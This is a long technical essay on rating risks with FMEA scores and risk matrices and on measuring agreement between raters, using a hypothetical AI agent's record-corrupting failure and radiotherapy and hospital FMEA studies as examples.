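Until 2019, suppliers to both American and European carmakers had to work with two FMEA handbooks and two sets of rating tables, which caused some confusion, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) by VDA QMC, the quality centre of the German car industry association. The association and AIAG then merged the handbooks and replaced the RPN with a lookup table called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced Action Priority.

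A team finds its severity score in the table, then occurrence, then detection, and reads off High, Medium or Low. High means that the team must act or write down a strong justification for not acting. Medium means that it should do one or the other, and Low requires nothing. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condensed the table into a grid. This is the part for severity 9 and 10:

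| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least, and it needs only the order of the scores. It separates many failures that have the same RPN. For example, severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6 and 2 give the same RPN as scores of 2, 6 and 10, but Barsalou shows that the table rates the first failure, which is life-threatening, as High and the second, which is barely noticeable, as Low.

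Because the table groups scores into bands, raters can also disagree somewhat on the scores and still reach the same rating. For example, one rater may give 9, 4 and 7 and another 10, 5 and 10. Their RPNs are 252 and 500, but both sets of scores are rated High in the table.

The table can make a disagreement between raters worse at the edges of the bands. With a severity of 10 and a detection of 8, raising occurrence from 1 to 2 changes the rating from Low to High. Many AI failures that people worry about are severe, hard to notice and almost never seen, and those are the failures for which raters can't settle whether occurrence is a 1 or a 2. Barsalou notes that a low occurrence score may mean the cause cannot happen. If so, a team shouldn't give a 1 just because it hasn't yet seen a case.

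Barsalou also compared the methods on 10,000 simulated sets of scores. About 32% were rated High and 21% Medium, while 51% had an RPN of at least 100, a common cut-off. Of the sets rated Low, 625 reached that cut-off. The simulation had no raters and used every score equally often, which wouldn't happen in a real factory. It shows that the methods select different failures for action, but not which method people apply more consistently.

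### Rankings that come out backwards

This section has so far assumed that the scores are sound, but the bands behind them can make a ranking wrong even before the scores are combined. On COSO's probability scale, 10% up to 35% scores 2 and 35% up to 65% scores 3. In this example, a loss of $0.1 million to $1 million scores 2 and a loss of $1 million to $10 million scores 3.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Scores | Product | Expected loss |
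|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | $9 million | 2 and 3 | 6 | $3.06 million |
| B | 36% | $1.1 million | 3 and 3 | 9 | $0.396 million |

B gets the higher rating, although A's expected loss is about 7.7 times as large. If B's loss were $0.9 million, its product would drop to 6 and the two would tie.

Adding the scores still puts B ahead, 6 to 5. No sensible rule could put A first, because B's scores are at least as high as A's on both factors. The raters lost the information that would put A ahead when they scored both $9 million and $1.1 million as 3. The bands can also magnify small disagreements between raters. If one rater puts A's probability at 34% and another at 36%, their ratings for A are 6 and 9.

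Open-ended bands cause the same error with very frequent events. Krisper repeats an example about two fuel leaks, rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, so the leak with the larger single spill gets the higher rating, even though the other leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. A company could underrate an AI agent that makes a tiny error in thousands of jobs a day for the same reason.

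### Cox's argument

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked what properties a matrix must have to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the reasoning. In the setup, probability and impact each run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, and the true risk is their product. The matrix has green cells for the lowest priority, red cells for the highest, and possibly other colours between them.

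Such a matrix can't rank two risks of the same colour, so anyone relying on it alone has to choose between them at random. Cox therefore starts with a modest requirement, weak consistency, under which every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.

Even weak consistency rules out a red cell next to a green one. Suppose a green cell covers probabilities and impacts from 0.4 to 0.6, and a red cell beside it covers the same probabilities with impacts from 0.6 to 0.8. A risk with probability 0.59 and impact 0.59 is green, but its true size (probability times impact) is 0.35, which is larger than the 0.25 of a red risk with probability 0.41 and impact 0.61. Weak consistency also rules out red in the lowest row or column, because those cells contain risks with a probability or impact close to zero, so their true size is close to zero too. A matrix therefore needs at least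 three colours.

Cox adds two more requirements. The first, betweenness, is that a small increase in probability and impact must not turn a green risk red without passing through another colour. The second, consistent colouring, is that equal risks should get the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve consistent colouring, because lines of equal risk are curves and the cells are rectangles, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

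Under all three requirements, the lowest row and column must be entirely green, and the second-lowest row and column can't contain any red. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets these requirements, and it has a single red cell, where the highest row and column meet. A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible colouring, with four red cells.

Under Cox's theorem, a 24% chance of the worst loss on the scale has to be green in a four-by-four matrix, because the bottom row covers probabilities up to 25%. Few boards would accept that, and they could reasonably reply that risk isn't just probability times impact. Primatech, in its advice on designing matrices, notes that companies often build in an aversion to events with high consequences. Cox's theorem doesn't apply to a company that does this, but the company then needs some other standard for judging whether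 its colours are right.

Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when probability and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier risks tend to be milder. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide both scales at 0.5 and be used for risks whose probability and impact always add up to 0.8. A risk with 0.4 on both scales is rated low, although its true size (probability times impact) is 0.16. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.1 is rated medium because it is high on one scale, but its true size is only 0.07. In this example, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. The agent's register has the same negative correlation, because wrong changes to single records are frequent and do little harm, while deletion of the database is rare and disastrous.

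### What defenders of matrices reply

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but argues that they keep workshops on track, draw attention to the biggest risks, bring some consistency to prioritising, and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that Cox studied poorly defined matrices in isolation from their inputs. He compares this to a laboratory finding about a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't describe how people use the drug.

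He has a point about how often errors occur, since that depends on which risks a company has. But the limits on colouring hold for any inputs, as long as the company accepts Cox's definition of risk and the equal bands.

Better design removes some faults. With closed tenfold bands, the lowest row no longer contains risks of almost zero size, so it can include red cells. Two risks whose summed scores differ by at least two points will always be in the right order, because their ranges of yearly loss don't overlap. A designer can therefore satisfy weak consistency by leaving a yellow diagonal between green and red. However, few designers seem to take this much care. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports on a review that found inconsistent colours in most of the published matrices it examined, including some red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

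The design of a rating scheme can't do much about borderline cases, and a new failure may plausibly fit scores across half the scale. Primatech advises setting neighbouring risk levels far enough apart to be meaningful given the uncertainty in the estimates. The agent's record fits any likelihood score from 2 to 4, so following that advice would leave the company with perhaps two levels.

Defenders also say that a matrix is only a screening tool. Curtis and Carey describe a common two-stage process in which a company screens all its risks with scores and then analyses the most important ones quantitatively. This can work if the matrix reliably separates the highest risks from the lowest and the raters know roughly where each risk belongs, but they may not know this for a new failure. If a rater gives a low likelihood because nobody has seen a case, the failure can be rated green and never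 reach the second stage, where someone might have noticed how little evidence there was.

The claim about discussion is the strongest. Even Shebl and colleagues, who rejected the RPN's arithmetic, concluded that FMEA helps people from different professions map and understand a process. But a team can have that discussion without multiplying scores. Wolters Kluwer recommends spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more on how accidents could happen and whether the critical controls are reliable. Krisper would go further and replace the scores with probabilities and ranges.

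### Adding detectability and velocity

With only likelihood and impact, scores of 3 and 4 multiply to 12. Lowering both by a point gives 6 and raising both by a point gives 20, a range of just over threefold. The two extra factors widened this range to elevenfold. Exact agreement also becomes rarer as factors are added. If two raters have a 60% chance of agreeing on each factor, independently of the others, they agree on both of two factors 36% of the time and on all four only 13% of the time.

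Extra factors could still improve a ranking if they captured real differences between risks that likelihood and impact miss, but new failures may not differ much in these ways. Krisper points out that a factor with the same score for every risk doesn't affect the ranking. Companies seldom have checks for failures they didn't expect, so most new failures probably deserve a 4 or a 5 for detectability. Much of the variation in detectability scores would then come from the raters rather than the failures.

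Multiplying by detectability is also wrong in principle. Let $N$ be the number of cases a year, $d$ the share that the checks catch early, and $H$ the harm per case. Then

$$\text{yearly loss}=N\left[d\,H_{\text{early}}+(1-d)\,H_{\text{late}}\right].$$

Suppose the agent corrupts 12 records a year, and each costs customers $5,000 if an engineer finds it after a day and $300,000 if it stays hidden for sixty days. Raising $d$ from 30% to 70% cuts the yearly loss from about $2.5 million to $1.1 million. Suppose instead that the agent sends 12 customer files to strangers. The harm is the same whenever the company finds out, so raising $d$ doesn't reduce it. On the scales written for the agent, though, the detectability score falls from 3 to 2 in both cases, which lowers the product by a third.

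How much detection helps therefore depends on velocity. The 2019 car handbook accounts for this in its method for systems that monitor themselves while driving. The monitoring gets a 10, the worst score, if it doesn't catch a fault and respond before the fault can cause a hazard. This rule treats speed as a deadline for detection, so raters don't need to multiply by a separate velocity score.

Curtis and Carey also leave speed of onset out of the main calculation. They use it afterwards to adjust the ranking, and show it on their heat map as the size of each dot. In their sample data, "new substitutes available" averages 4.5 for impact and 3.6 for likelihood, a product of 16.2, and has a speed score of 1. "Exchange rate fluctuations" averages 2.7 and 4.1, a product of 11.1, and has a speed score of 4. Multiplying by speed would leave the substitutes at 16.2 and raise exchange rates to 44.3,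 so a risk with much less impact would rank far higher because of its speed.

For the agent, suppose the engineer scores 3 for likelihood, 1 for impact, 4 for detectability and 2 for velocity, and the security analyst scores 4, 1, 5 and 4. Multiplying only likelihood and impact gives 3 for the engineer and 4 for the analyst, while multiplying all four factors gives 24 and 80. Velocity contributes most to that larger gap, because the engineer expects a wrong record to harm nobody until the next billing run and the analyst expects harm the same day.

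## Measuring agreement between raters

The company can't judge whether its scheme works from the engineer's 24 and the analyst's 80 alone, because the two may disagree only about this agent or about every new failure they are shown. To find out which, it needs more failures, more raters, and a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It should run this test before it relies on the scheme, because managers who have already argued over a register can no longer give independent scores.

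### Designing the study

The company first writes the cases. Each describes one failure in about a page, covering what the system does, how heavily people use it, what went wrong and which controls were in place. Every rater gets the same pages and nothing else, and nobody edits them once the first rater has started. If the analyst had read the server logs and the lawyer hadn't, their scores might differ because of the logs rather than the scales.

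Fixed cases will probably make raters agree better in the study than they do in the register, because in ordinary work they look for their own evidence. A badly written case can also mislead every rater in the same way. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on how developers test AI agents, points out that raters who all see the same distorted input can agree perfectly about it. If a case leaves out that the agent's key could delete the database, five matching low scores for impact are very weak evidence that the impact is low.

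The raters first score a few practice cases, which don't count. They then score the real cases alone, each in a different random order, and discuss them only after everyone has finished scoring. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that when people settle on a score together, the most experienced person may have the most influence. They also suggest including raters with different levels of experience. For a risk register, the raters should be the people who will fill it in.

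A study should report agreement separately for familiar and new failures. The familiar group might include a stolen laptop and a supplier's bankruptcy, and the new group the agent's unauthorised change. If raters disagree about both groups, the problem is probably the scales. If they disagree only about the new group, the lack of a track record is a more likely cause, provided both groups have a similar mix of mild and serious failures.

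Small studies give very imprecise results. If two raters agree on 18 of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of agreement runs from 68% to 99%. If they agree on 54 of 60, it runs from 79% to 96%. Geijer and colleagues cite a suggestion to use at least 30 varied cases and three raters for the intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement. A study of hospital scans, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, calculated that a test with 90% power would need 59 scans.

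With 30 familiar and 30 new failures and four factors, each rater has to give 240 scores, which is a lot of work for a finance director. The company can instead have everyone score the same ten or so cases and divide the rest into batches. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with threats to AI payment agents. The company then needs an agreement statistic that allows for missing ratings.

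### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same score:

$$p_o=\frac{\text{cases with the same score}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Some of that agreement may be luck. In an example from AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, two raters sort 100 people into two categories and agree on 75 of them. One rater puts 55 people in the first category and the other puts 40 there. If they had sorted people at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about $0.55\times0.40+0.45\times0.60=49\%$ of them.

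Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above this chance level with the most that was possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.49}{1-0.49}\approx0.51.$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting agreement across all pairs of raters.

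Suppose two raters read 20 accounts of failures and label each one High or not High. They agree that 18 are not High, and each rater calls a different one of the other two High. The table compares this result with a case in which they also disagree on two failures, but the labels are split evenly between High and not High. The last row gives AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| | Mostly not High | Evenly split |
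|---|---|---|
| Both say High | 0 | 9 |
| Both say not High | 18 | 9 |
| Only the first says High | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second says High | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first column, each rater says "not High" 95% of the time. Two people who did that without reading anything would agree on

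$$p_e=0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$$

of the cases. The raters managed only 0.90, so kappa is slightly negative. In the second column, each rater says High half the time, chance agreement is only 0.5, and the same 90% looks impressive.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat it as a defect and say that kappa gives biased estimates in such conditions. But kappa is the more useful measure for a company that sends every High failure to its board. Between them, the two raters rated two failures High and agreed on neither. In the evenly split example, they agreed on nine of the eleven that at least one of them rated High.

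Kappa is also very unstable when High ratings are rare. If the second rater had also rated the first rater's High case as High, that change to one of the 40 ratings would have raised kappa from −0.05 to 0.64. If neither rater had rated anything High, kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The company can reduce this problem by choosing cases that it expects to split more evenly between ratings.

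### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_\gamma}{1-p_\gamma},\qquad p_\gamma=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\pi_k(1-\pi_k),$$

where $q$ is the number of categories and $\pi_k$ is the average share of cases that the raters put in category $k$. With two categories, $p_\gamma$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$. In the lopsided example it is $2\times0.05\times0.95=0.095$, and AC1 is $(0.90-0.095)/0.905=0.89$.

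Gwet assumes that raters are sure about some cases and guess at the others. If guesses are like coin tosses, a lot of guessing would produce a fairly even split. A lopsided split therefore suggests little guessing, so the correction for chance agreement is smaller. AgreeStat's chapter from Gwet's handbook adds that Cohen's $p_e$ is a probability of agreement only if the two raters answer independently, and people who have read the same case don't.

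Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*, which is odd to subtract from their agreement. They show that AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as it can be. For example, if each rater calls exactly one of the 20 failures High, they must agree on at least 18, and AC1 is 0.89 even when they agree on only 18.

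Their objection seems right if the question is whether raters can identify the same serious failures. AC1 is more useful for showing that two raters rarely disagree, but percentage agreement already shows that.

The choice of statistic also matters with real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnosis of the same patients.

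### Scores that have an order

Ordinary kappa and AC1 treat a 4 and a 5 as just as different as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the first rater scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $d_{ij}$ is the penalty. The penalty is $|i-j|$ with linear weights and $(i-j)^2$ with quadratic weights. On a five-point scale, this amounts to giving partial credit as follows:

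| Points apart | Credit with linear weights | Credit with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

AC2 applies the same credits $w_{kl}$ to Gwet's method. For two raters,

$$\text{AC2}=\frac{p_w-p_{\gamma w}}{1-p_{\gamma w}},\qquad p_w=\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}O_{kl},\qquad p_{\gamma w}=\frac{\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}}{q(q-1)}\sum_k\pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

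Quadratic credits are high for small disagreements, which can make AC2 misleadingly high. Suppose two raters using a five-point scale ignore the cases and each toss a coin every time to choose between a 3 and a 4. They match half the time and are one point apart otherwise, so $p_w$ is about 0.97. Since $p_{\gamma w}$ is about 0.47, AC2 is about 0.94, while weighted kappa is 0.

Both numbers are correct for the coin-tossers, whose scores are never more than a point apart but contain no information about the failures. Risk raters who are unsure about a new failure may well stay near the middle of the scale, so a company that reports only AC2 could mistake their caution for agreement about the risk. The gap can also be large in real studies. In the study by Aviv and colleagues, the same ratings gave an AC2 of 0.984 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.802.

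### Krippendorff's alpha and missing ratings

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same case. $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. Alpha is 0 when ratings of the same case differ, on average, as much as ratings picked at random.

The analyst chooses how to measure distance. For labels such as High and not High, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The ordinal version counts how many of the study's ratings fall between two scores, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. Alpha works with any number of raters, but the kappa paradox still affects it, and its value for the lopsided example is −0.03.

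Alpha can handle missing ratings without special treatment because it compares whatever pairs of ratings a case has. If the lawyer scores only 12 of the 30 new failures, those 12 scores still count. Only cases with a single rating drop out. AC2 can also handle missing ratings, but Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every case.

No formula can correct for missing ratings when the gaps follow a pattern. Raters who can skip cases will probably skip the hardest ones, so the remaining ratings will agree more than the full set would. The company should therefore assign the batches itself and count how many scores raters left blank in each group.

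### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as amounts and divides their variance into parts. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance between failures, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between raters who are generally stricter or more lenient, and $\sigma_E^2$ whatever is left. For a single rater and for the mean of $m$ raters,

$$\text{ICC}_1=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \text{ICC}_m=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2+(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2)/m}.$$

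The ICC for the mean of several raters is always at least as high as the ICC for one rater, because averaging cancels some of the noise. If the ICC is 0.3 for one rater, it is 0.68 for the mean of five. A company can quote 0.68 only if its risk register records the average of five people's scores. If one manager fills in the register, the correct figure is 0.3.

These formulas measure agreement on the actual scores. Another version, called consistency, ignores differences in how strict raters are overall by leaving out $\sigma_R^2$. If one rater scores four failures 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is a perfect 1, while the agreement ICC is 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking the failures in one person's list, but a company that combines lists from several teams, or acts on every score above 4, needs agreement.

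Familiar and new failures need separate results because pooling them can raise the ICC. Suppose that $\sigma_F^2$ is 0.25 within each group and the other two variances add up to 0.5, so the ICC is 0.33 in both. If familiar failures average 2, new ones average 4, and the groups are the same size, pooling them adds 1 to the variance between failures. The ICC rises to $1.25/1.75=0.71$, although the raters are no better at telling one new failure from another.

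| Statistic | Number of raters | Uses the order of scores | Handles missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 2 | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | 2 or more | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 2 or more | Yes, in its ordinal form | Yes |
| ICC | 2 or more | Yes, assuming equal steps | Only with extra modelling |
| AC1 | 2 or more | No | Yes |
| AC2 | 2 or more | Yes | Yes |

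For five people using five-point scales, ordinal alpha is probably the best main statistic, reported with the percentages of exact matches and of scores within one point. The ICC is worth adding because it can be converted into a margin of error. It assumes equal steps between scores, which is doubtful for most risk scales but more reasonable for the agent's likelihood and impact scales because they use tenfold bands. irrCAC, a free package for the programming language R, calculates most of the other statistics from a plain table of ratings.

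Caban looked at 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. He picked the papers by hand, so the share may not hold for the whole field.

### What counts as good agreement

Many studies translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values below zero indicate poor agreement, values from zero to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

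Two disagreements over 20 failures count as "poor" agreement in the lopsided example and "substantial" agreement in the evenly split one, so these labels can mean little. Applying them to AC1 would change "poor" to "almost perfect", and Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use them for AC1. Kappa also depends on the number of categories, so a kappa of 0.5 on a two-point scale doesn't indicate the same level of agreement as 0.5 on a five-point scale.

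Caban proposes cut-offs for alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. Requiring more agreement when the stakes are higher is sensible, but these numbers are conventions too. Geijer and colleagues note that a level of agreement can be good enough for one use and too low for another.

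Any cut-off also needs a confidence interval, which researchers usually get by bootstrapping. A computer randomly draws as many cases as the original study had, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula many researchers use for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals.

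The interval is calculated as if the cases were a sample from a larger population, which AgreeStat advises researchers to define at the start. They can do this for stolen laptops, but next year's new AI failures may look nothing like this year's, and a narrow interval doesn't account for that.

### From reliability to a margin of error

A company deciding what to do about a failure needs to know how many points a score could be off. If $r$ is the reliability of a single rating, such as the single-rater ICC, then $1-r$ is the share of the variance that comes from the raters rather than the failures. The typical error is therefore

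$$SD\times\sqrt{1-r},$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation of all the single scores. If the errors are roughly normal, 95% of ratings fall within 1.96 times this amount of the average that a very large panel of similar raters would give.

With a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.3, the margin is $1.96\times\sqrt{0.7}$, or about ±1.6 points. If the panel's average is 3, a single rater could easily give anything from 1.4 to 4.6, which is most of a five-point scale. With a reliability of 0.8, the margin is about ±0.9. These figures are rough near the ends of the scale, since raters can't give a 0 or a 6. They also don't measure whether the panel is right.

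The margin matters most near a threshold. Suppose a company allows overall ratings between whole numbers and escalates every failure rated 3.5 or higher to senior managers. The table shows how often a single rater's score would fall on the opposite side of 3.5 from the large panel's, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance of the panel's average from the threshold | Reliability 0.3 | Reliability 0.8 |
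|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 38% | 29% |
| 0.5 points | 28% | 13% |
| 1 point | 12% | 1% |
| 1.5 points | 4% | under 0.1% |

If the panel would give the agent's failure a 4, a single rater with a reliability of 0.3 would have more than a 25% chance of not escalating it. Even good reliability doesn't help much when the panel's average is close to 3.5.

The effect on a whole register depends on how many failures score near the escalation threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is at their mean, two raters make different escalation decisions about a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the failures, where $r$ is the reliability. For a reliability of 0.3, that share is 40%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. For a reliability of 0.8, which meets the strictest of Caban's cut-offs, it is still 20%, so one escalation decision in five could depend on which manager did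 the rating.

The margin of error is also better than the ICC for comparing familiar failures with new ones. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.5 in both groups. The familiar failures range from trivial to disastrous, with a variance of 2 between them, while the new ones all look fairly serious and have a variance of only 0.5. The margin of error is ±1.4 points in both groups, but the ICC is 0.8 for the familiar failures and 0.5 for the new ones. The ICC is lower for the new failures because they are closer together and so harder to rank, not because raters are less consistent about them.

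### Reporting each factor separately

The company should report agreement for likelihood, impact, detectability and velocity as well as for the overall rating. Most of the gap between the engineer's 24 and the analyst's 80 comes from velocity, but the overall ratings alone don't show this. The company can address that disagreement, for example by telling raters when to start timing.

Two raters can also reach the same overall rating while disagreeing about the factors. For instance, they may count the damage from late discovery under different factors and happen to get the same product. Their products may then differ for a failure where late discovery does no extra damage.

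In the Brazilian doctoral thesis *Uma abordagem para FMEA baseada em métodos quantitativos*, Dalosto (2018) checks agreement in FMEA scoring the way engineers check a factory gauge, where several people measure the same parts. He analyses severity, occurrence, detection and the RPN separately, and concludes that the scores in the four FMEAs he examined were subjective.

The company gets ten coefficients, because it measures agreement on four factors and an overall rating for each of two groups of failures. The lowest will probably be low partly by chance, so before rewriting an anchor, the company should check how far that coefficient's confidence interval overlaps the others.

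## How consistently people rate familiar failures

Most of the evidence on whether people agree about risk scores comes from hospitals, and much of it from radiotherapy departments that use FMEA. The raters scored failures in work they know well, such as medicine given at the wrong time. If they can't agree about those failures, a company can hardly expect its engineer and its lawyer to agree about an AI agent. None of the studies had a scale for velocity, so they cover only three of the four factors, which are called occurrence (likelihood), severity (impact) and detectability in FMEA.

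### Two teams, one hospital process

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams carry out the same FMEA separately. The 14 participants worked at two London teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust that shared antibiotic guidelines. Each team of seven included at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. Both teams studied how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can harm the kidneys if staff get the dose wrong. Each team met four times for 90 minutes, followed the same ground rules, and had to reach a consensus on every score, using the same 10-point scales with written anchors.

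The teams drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, about a third of each. None of the 17 got the same RPN from both teams. These are some of them:

| Failure | RPN, team one | RPN, team two |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Nurse mixes the drug with the wrong fluid | 90 | 288 |
| Doctor doesn't see the test results | 168 | 280 |
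| Nobody tells the nurse about a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| No doctor writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |

Team two's RPNs for the 17 shared failures add up to 4,518, nearly four times team one's 1,165. Team two did not simply score everything higher, because the teams also ranked the failures differently. The rank correlation between their RPNs is only about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

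The two teams had no failures in common among their top five. If the hospitals had acted on every failure with an RPN of 168 or more, they would have had three to deal with from team one's analysis and 34 from team two's. With a cut-off of 200, they would have had none from team one's analysis.

Shebl compared the teams' scores on each factor using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. For the shared failures, the scores differed significantly on severity (p = 0.028) and detectability (p = 0.010), but not on occurrence (p = 0.069). The occurrence result doesn't show that the teams agreed, because the test doesn't account for which score belongs to which failure. If one team gave two failures an 8 and a 2, and the other gave them a 2 and an 8, the test would show no difference.

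Across the full lists, team two's RPNs add up to 3.2 times team one's. Leaving detectability out of the product lowers the ratio to 1.7.

Each team settled its scores by consensus, so the study in effect had only two raters and can't show how much people within a team disagreed. Team one included a laboratory manager, while four of the seven people in team two were pharmacists. Shebl thinks this difference may have influenced which failures the teams found and how they scored them.

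### Comparing the scores with reported incidents

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with three years of reports in the trust's incident database. They found 22 relevant incidents, 13 of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. Neither team had thought of omitted doses in six hours of meetings.

The teams also rated the failures as more frequent and more severe than the incident reports indicated. They expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The reports recorded little or no harm, but most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have pictured the worst outcome, whereas the people reporting an incident had seen what happened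 to the patient.

The correlation between the teams' scores and the ratings in the database was 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. Neither was statistically significant, and Shebl and colleagues treat this as evidence against FMEA. But a correlation as high as 0.77 misses the usual 5% significance level only if there are about seven pairs of scores or fewer, so the study had too little data to show whether the teams' probability scores were accurate.

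The database is also an imperfect standard. It contains only the incidents that someone chose to report, and Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* that earlier research on children's hospital care found low rates of error reporting. The ratings of how likely an incident was to recur were also judgments, made by whoever filled in the report. The omitted doses are stronger evidence against the teams' work, because under-reporting can't explain why a failure that staff did report was missing from both lists.

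### Several raters, one list

Radiotherapy studies usually give all raters the same list of failures, so any disagreement comes from the scoring. Most studies use 10-point scales from a 2016 report by the AAPM, an American association of medical physicists.

Disagreement can be large even within one department. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre independently scored 34 failures in lung radiotherapy before they met. For half of the failures, their scores on at least one factor differed by more than 5 points.

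In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied a technique that tracks a metal marker in the patient's body and fires the proton beam only when the marker is in the planned position. Their centre in Singapore had treated just 15 patients this way, so these failures are less familiar than most in this section. Three physicists scored 96 failures across seven stages of the treatment. The table shows the lowest and highest intraclass correlation (ICC) among the stages.

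| | Lowest ICC | Highest ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Severity | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Detectability | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| RPN | 0.46 | 0.95 |

The physicists agreed well on severity at every stage, but less reliably on the other two factors. These figures are rough, since one stage had only five failures and another had six. Koh and colleagues also don't say whether the ICCs apply to a single rater or to the average of several, which would give higher values.

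Three radiation therapists, the staff who operate the machine, scored the 47 failures in two of the stages. When Koh and colleagues added the therapists' scores to the physicists', the ICC for detectability fell from 0.95 to 0.39 in one stage and from 0.89 to 0.30 in the other, which was the treatment itself. The ICC for occurrence in the treatment stage also fell, from 0.80 to 0.46.

For example, a patient may move after the scan that staff use to line up the beam. The physicists scored this failure between 8 and 10 for detectability, meaning that it would be very hard to notice, but at least one therapist gave it a 1, meaning that staff would almost certainly notice it. The six raters agreed more closely on severity, with scores between 3 and 5.

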